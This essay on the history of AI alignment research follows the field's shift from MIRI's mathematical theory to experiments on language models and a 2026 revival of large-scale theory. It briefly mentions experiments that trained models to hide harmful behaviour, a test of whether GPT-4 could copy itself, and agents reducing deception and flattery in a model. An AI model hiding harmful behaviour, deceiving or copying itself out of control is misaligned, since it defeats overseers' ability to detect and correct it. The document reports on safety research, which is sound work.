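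Some researchers later switched from theory to experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a paper by Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI researcher, that compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. He went on to lead experiments at Anthropic in which researchers deliberately trained language models to hide harmful behaviour. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is a public adaptation of a document he wrote for his Anthropic colleagues.

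In 2021 Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he returned from experiments to mathematics. One ARC team tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, but his own main project was a theory of how to explain a neural network's behaviour with something weaker than a proof. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, so he went back to theory just as experiments on language models were becoming much more informative. He may have always liked theory, or thought that too few people were doing it.

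### Theorists who carried on

Scott Garrabrant, whose name comes first on *Logical Induction*, never switched to empirical work. In 2020 he published Cartesian Frames, a mathematical description of what it means for an agent to have a choice. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do and a column for each thing the rest of the world could do. Each entry is the outcome when the two are combined. The same world can be divided into agent and surroundings in many ways, and Garrabrant studied how the resulting tables are related.

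That year Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents that are too small to model the whole world. Such an agent keeps a set of possible probabilities and picks the action with the best worst case. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads between 30% and 70% of the time, and it can pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. In the worst case, the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the agent loses 10 cents on average, so it declines the ticket. MIRI (2020) called these two projects its most interesting public research of the year.

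In June 2024 the agent foundations team left MIRI. MIRI (2024) said that Garrabrant and others would continue as independent researchers. Another member, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work for over a month and had no funding yet, but he was going back to his research.

The team's departure from MIRI tests the socialisation explanation. If people did theory because MIRI rewarded it, they should have moved away from theory once MIRI stopped paying them, especially when AI companies were hiring people to experiment on language models. Two years later, Ngo (2026) wrote in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that the former team was still doing "a lot of great thinking". This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because after a decade of logic the team's members would have had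 to start again as beginners in machine learning, and they still had admirers on LessWrong.

Garrabrant and Kosoy kept doing theory after capable systems existed, so the lack of such systems can't have been the only reason for doing it. A defender of the weak era claim can reply that today's systems are still not superintelligent, so experiments on them may mislead. But anyone can give that reply until a superintelligent machine exists, by which time it may be too late to experiment. A researcher's choice of work therefore depends on both the current technology and how different they expect future machines to be.

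### MIRI turns to engineering

MIRI's leaders changed their view of future AI at about the same time as Christiano. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now expected AGI somewhat sooner, partly because AlphaGo had shown how far existing techniques could go with more computing power and no great conceptual advance. They also thought it more likely than before that AGI would share features with existing machine learning.

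The previous year, MIRI had added its machine-learning agenda to its agent-foundations agenda. Progress on the two was very uneven. Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make on each topic and later scored the results from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress).

| Topic | 2015: predicted, achieved | 2016: predicted, achieved | Prediction for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and how a reasoner learns about a world it is part of | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
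| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about more intelligent successors | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating programmers' mistakes | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what a machine should value | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

MIRI classed most of its machine-learning agenda under the last two topics, which were the least successful. Jessica Taylor, who led that agenda, was by then working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on a problem about idealised reasoning procedures. Progress may have been uneven because MIRI had hired people who were good at logic, and they made progress where logic helped. The topics may also have differed in difficulty. Soares scored each topic by its largest technical result, which favours theorems over many small improvements.

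MIRI also began to hire programmers. In April 2017 it wanted software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. By December, MIRI (2017) was planning to add about ten research staff over two years, mostly engineers and preferably with machine-learning experience. Two of its first engineers resembled the people MIRI had always recruited. Jesse Liptrap had worked at Google and had a doctorate in mathematics, and Nick Tarleton had attended MIRI's first summer fellows programme.

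Most of MIRI's engineering work was separate from the general turn to experiments. In 2018 MIRI explained that its engineers were building software to test the researchers' intuitions. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic. They hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors. MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", and it reported that one of its best-known recruits was the Haskell programmer Edward Kmett.

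MIRI's engineers ran some experiments. One theme of their work was putting alignment problems into computational environments, using deeper problems than others had tried. But MIRI kept most of its results private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work involved systems that learned. Christiano and Leike studied neural networks because advanced AI might be made of them, while MIRI's engineers mostly wanted to replace neural networks with something easier to understand.

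The same document contains the clearest statement that MIRI's staff shared a taste. MIRI admitted that it had once required an "extremely close fit" on research taste when hiring. It said that, besides wanting humanity to survive, most of its staff shared a liking for the foundations of things, and that "many of us came in with this taste". Many had studied fundamental physics, and the programmers tended to be interested in type theory, formal logic or probability. This is good evidence for selection, though MIRI had a reason to stress the taste because it was advertising for people who shared it.

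It also helps explain why MIRI and Christiano reacted differently to similar beliefs. Both had come to think that AGI might resemble existing machine learning. Christiano began training neural networks, while MIRI looked for a new foundation that might make them unnecessary. MIRI argued that systems built on existing principles would be too opaque to align, but its staff would also have enjoyed searching for foundations more than training networks.

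The search did not succeed. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress, and Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed". Money was not the obstacle, as MIRI had projected a 2020 budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million, about four times what it spent in 2016. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said the push had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. The employee, speaking personally in MIRI (2025), called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk".

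Some of MIRI's staff were more impressed by ChatGPT and GPT-4 than they had expected to be. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to find a technical solution in time, and wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Soares and Yudkowsky also thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent.

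Lisa Thiergart, who also worked at MIRI, disagreed and wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more staff for experiments. Language models had made experiments attractive elsewhere, but MIRI's leaders concluded from them that research of any kind would probably be too slow.

By then MIRI often advised researchers and engineers who did not fit its "unusual and constrained" niches to apply to Redwood Research, a nearby group that ran experiments. In 2012 a programmer who wanted to work on AI safety had few such groups to join. Once people had a choice of employers, they could choose the kind of work they preferred, and differences in preference that had mattered little before 2017 became visible.

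### People who switched and people who arrived

The share of alignment researchers doing theory can fall because theorists switch to other work or because newcomers arrive who never did theory. In an invented example, a field starts with 20 people, 18 of whom do theory. Ten years later, all 20 are still there, but only nine of them do theory. Another 180 people have joined, 18 of whom do theory. The share has fallen from 90% to 13.5% (27 of 200).

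If nobody leaves, the fall is

*w* × (*s* − *v*) + (1 − *w*) × (*s* − *n*)

Here *w* is the original members' share of the final field, *s* is the proportion of them who did theory at the start, *v* is the proportion who do it now, and *n* is the proportion of newcomers who do it. In the example:

- switching: 0.1 × (90 − 45) = 4.5 points
- newcomers: 0.9 × (90 − 10) = 72 points

Half the original theorists changed their work, but this accounts for only 4.5 points of the 76.5-point fall in theory's share. The number of theorists still rose, from 18 to 27.

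The real field has probably also grown enough for newcomers to account for most of the shift away from theory. Suppose it had 100 technical researchers in 2016 and has 600 now, and that the share doing theory has fallen from 90% to 20%. Even if all 100 stayed and every theorist among them gave up theory, their switch would account for only 15 of the 70 percentage points. Christiano and Leike may have changed what newcomers wanted to do, but their own change of work barely affects the share of the field doing theory.

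This fits both the selection explanation and the era explanation. Newcomers may run experiments because they came by routes other than the rationalist community, or because anyone who enters the field now can study language models. Separating the two explanations requires looking at newcomers who did come through that community.

Publication counts are a poor way to tell whether recruitment or timing made early alignment research theoretical. *AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed 383 papers, collected up to November 2023, and found that about 10% proposed algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing them. The largest group developed and tested algorithms for purposes such as resisting attacks or noisy data. But the review left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much agent foundations work appears. It also included many papers by people who never mentioned advanced AI,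 and it did not record how authors had entered the field.

The share of theoretical papers can also fall while their number stays the same. Silva's study of conference papers found only about six on agent foundations in 2020. Six papers out of a thousand would be 0.6%, the share in 2025, so theorists may have published as much as before.

Training programmes may be more informative. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors in Berkeley, originally had the word "theory" in its name. Participants work on their mentors' topics, so a cohort full of experiments might reflect the mentors' preferences rather than the newcomers'. It would be better to compare the mentors that long-time LessWrong readers applied to with those that other applicants chose.

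Ngo's rough impression is that AI safety has two parts. One is linked to effective altruism and includes most safety teams at AI companies and most of the money and jobs. The other is linked to LessWrong, and he thinks many people in it now work on AI governance, while others study the personalities that language models take on or continue with agent foundations. If he is right, people who enter the field through the rationalist community no longer work mainly on theory, but not all of them run experiments.

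### Funders, companies and easy results

Experiments may have become popular partly because better machines made them profitable. *What just happened?* dates the shift toward experiments to the years when OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. Ngo says Christiano's writing persuaded many researchers, but argues that the AI companies then used his ideas for their own purposes.

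Around 2018 there were three main proposals for supervising machines more capable than their supervisors: Christiano's iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving's debate and Leike's recursive reward modelling. In practice all three researchers worked mostly on training models with human feedback, which made the models more useful as well as better behaved. OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a language model trained this way to answers from one more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. Ngo thought this work differed little from what someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done.

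He also thinks the field tried too hard to please mainstream machine learning. His example in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* is situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. The idea made little sense to machine-learning researchers who thought of an AI system as something that maximises a reward. Alignment researchers worked hard to translate such ideas, and Ngo says that Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, pushed them to do it. He now considers this a significant mistake.

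Ngo saw some of these events from inside OpenAI, but he writes as a critic who wants researchers to answer for their choices. Several readers disputed his description of the field today. One said it was not useful to describe safety work at Anthropic as a single bloc with one way of thinking.

Funders still supported some theoretical work. In 2017, while MIRI was still publishing decision theory, Open Philanthropy was paying it $1.25 million a year under a three-year grant. That $1.25 million was most of what MIRI spent that year. AI companies probably had more influence than funders, because they offered salaries and access to the best models, and they hired people whose work needed those models.

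John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, gave another account in a December 2024 LessWrong essay. He compared the field to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that people who work on the hardest problems in alignment usually have little to show for it, while people who choose easier experiments get results. The second group then gets the jobs and attracts the next newcomers, so the field now selects for easy empirical work.

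A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers try hard theoretical problems and 50 run experiments. After a year, one in ten of the theorists has a result, compared with seven in ten of the experimentalists. If only people with results get jobs, five theorists and 35 experimentalists remain, and theory has fallen from 50% to 12.5% of the group. Nobody has changed their mind, and no employer has asked for experiments. (These figures are invented too.)

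The same process could have favoured theory in 2013. MIRI chose problems on which people could already do productive mathematics, and its researchers could produce theorems when few experiments seemed relevant to advanced AI. Wentworth's argument works best combined with the era explanation, because a field rewards visible results and the systems available at the time help determine which kind of work produces them. But he is a theorist explaining why most people chose other work. Experiments that yield results may also be the best available way to make AI safer, which would make choosing them good judgement.

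### The return of large-scale theory

If funders and employers had made theory unpopular, it should recover when they pay for it. In 2026 they began to do so on a scale that early researchers never had. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which ran a £30 million research fund, founded Resolution with Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of neural networks. Resolution plans to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By comparison, MIRI had seven research fellows in 2016.

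Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, helped develop training with human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind and led teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. He moved towards theory even though he knew better than almost anyone how to experiment on capable systems. His colleague Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics. Murfet may well have brought a taste for theory with him, but it came from mathematics rather than LessWrong.

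Irving told Reed, an interviewer at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that theory was underexplored because AI companies kept succeeding by tinkering. He also valued negative results, because a proof that some way of aligning AI must fail could justify slowing down or ruling out a dangerous training method.

Researchers from other fields have made similar arguments. The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) include cryptographers who want to define safety precisely and then design systems that meet the definition. RESI says that tests can find failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". Soares and Fallenstein had argued much the same in 2014. Karnofsky had drawn the opposite lesson from cryptography, because its security proofs often turn out to be flawed.

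Theorists from every early route now work alongside one another. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal on the scientific foundations of AI systems, has Kosoy, Murfet and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (co-author of the Berkeley paperclip paper) on its senior editorial board. Its advisers include Christiano, Hutter and Irving. They still disagree with some of their predecessors. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that in August 2026 Yudkowsky told Irving that aligning superintelligence was probably beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

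Much of the new theory is about different objects from the old. MIRI's researchers mostly studied ideal reasoners that nobody could build, while Resolution wants to explain how neural networks learn. It also hopes to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which would show that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Its researchers plan to prove this under simplifying assumptions, since they don't expect to prove it for real neural networks, and then change how people train real systems so that the assumptions come closer to being true.

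Resolution also plans to run experiments throughout, because a proof about a simplified model may not hold for the real one. This programme would have been hard to design in 2013, when there were no large language models to compare with the theory. The arrival of capable systems therefore changed theoretical research as well as reducing its share of the field. Agent foundations is still one of several areas that interest Resolution, but it no longer dominates.

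### Has AI made theory cheaper?

Another reason Resolution pursues theory now is that AI can do much of the mathematics. In October 2026 its researchers produced a computer-checked version of Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. The theorem shows how to replace surfaces that have sharp points or self-crossings with smooth ones. It matters for alignment because a neural network's errors form a landscape with many such points, whose shape affects what the network learns.

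Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, described how they did it:

1. A researcher worked with AI agents on a short plan for people to read and a 112-page plan divided into small steps.
2. One agent took charge of the detailed plan and started others to do the mathematics, write it in Lean and check that the work stayed on track. (Lean is a language in which a computer can check proofs.)
3. After about a week they had 600,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

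The project cost about 23 cents a line. Few alignment groups could have considered it before, because it would have taken experts far too long. Resolution has already used the result to extend its theory of how neural networks learn. But Hironaka proved the theorem in 1964, and the agents followed the published literature closely. The project shows that checking known mathematics has become much cheaper, but not that finding the right mathematics for alignment has.

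AI can find new proofs as well. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, an essay Scott Aaronson introduced on his blog, Braverman (2026) mentions recent AI proofs of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis and other problems of similar stature, and urges mathematicians to decide for themselves what they want mathematics to become. Deciding what to prove was always a large part of alignment theorists' work. Garrabrant and his colleagues, for example, had to find a definition of a logical inductor that was worth using before they could prove that one exists.

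dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimated that AI made them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it often did in minutes what would have taken them hours. If proving theorems takes up a fraction *f* of someone's time and AI reduces that time to nothing, their output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

Even instant proofs would produce at most a 50% gain if proving took one third of research time (*f* = 1/3) and the rest went to choosing questions, understanding the answers and writing them up. Resolution's founders agree that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

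Experiments now require fewer resources too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, including deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Each attempt took about half an hour on a single graphics processor. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise their own. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

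Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests could measure, so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked. Similarly, once theorists have stated a theorem, a computer can check the proof. Neither tests nor proof checking helps with a problem that nobody has yet defined, such as what it would mean for a superintelligent machine to share human values. AI has made theory easier, but it gives researchers a reason to move from experiments to theory only if theory is getting easier faster than experiments are.
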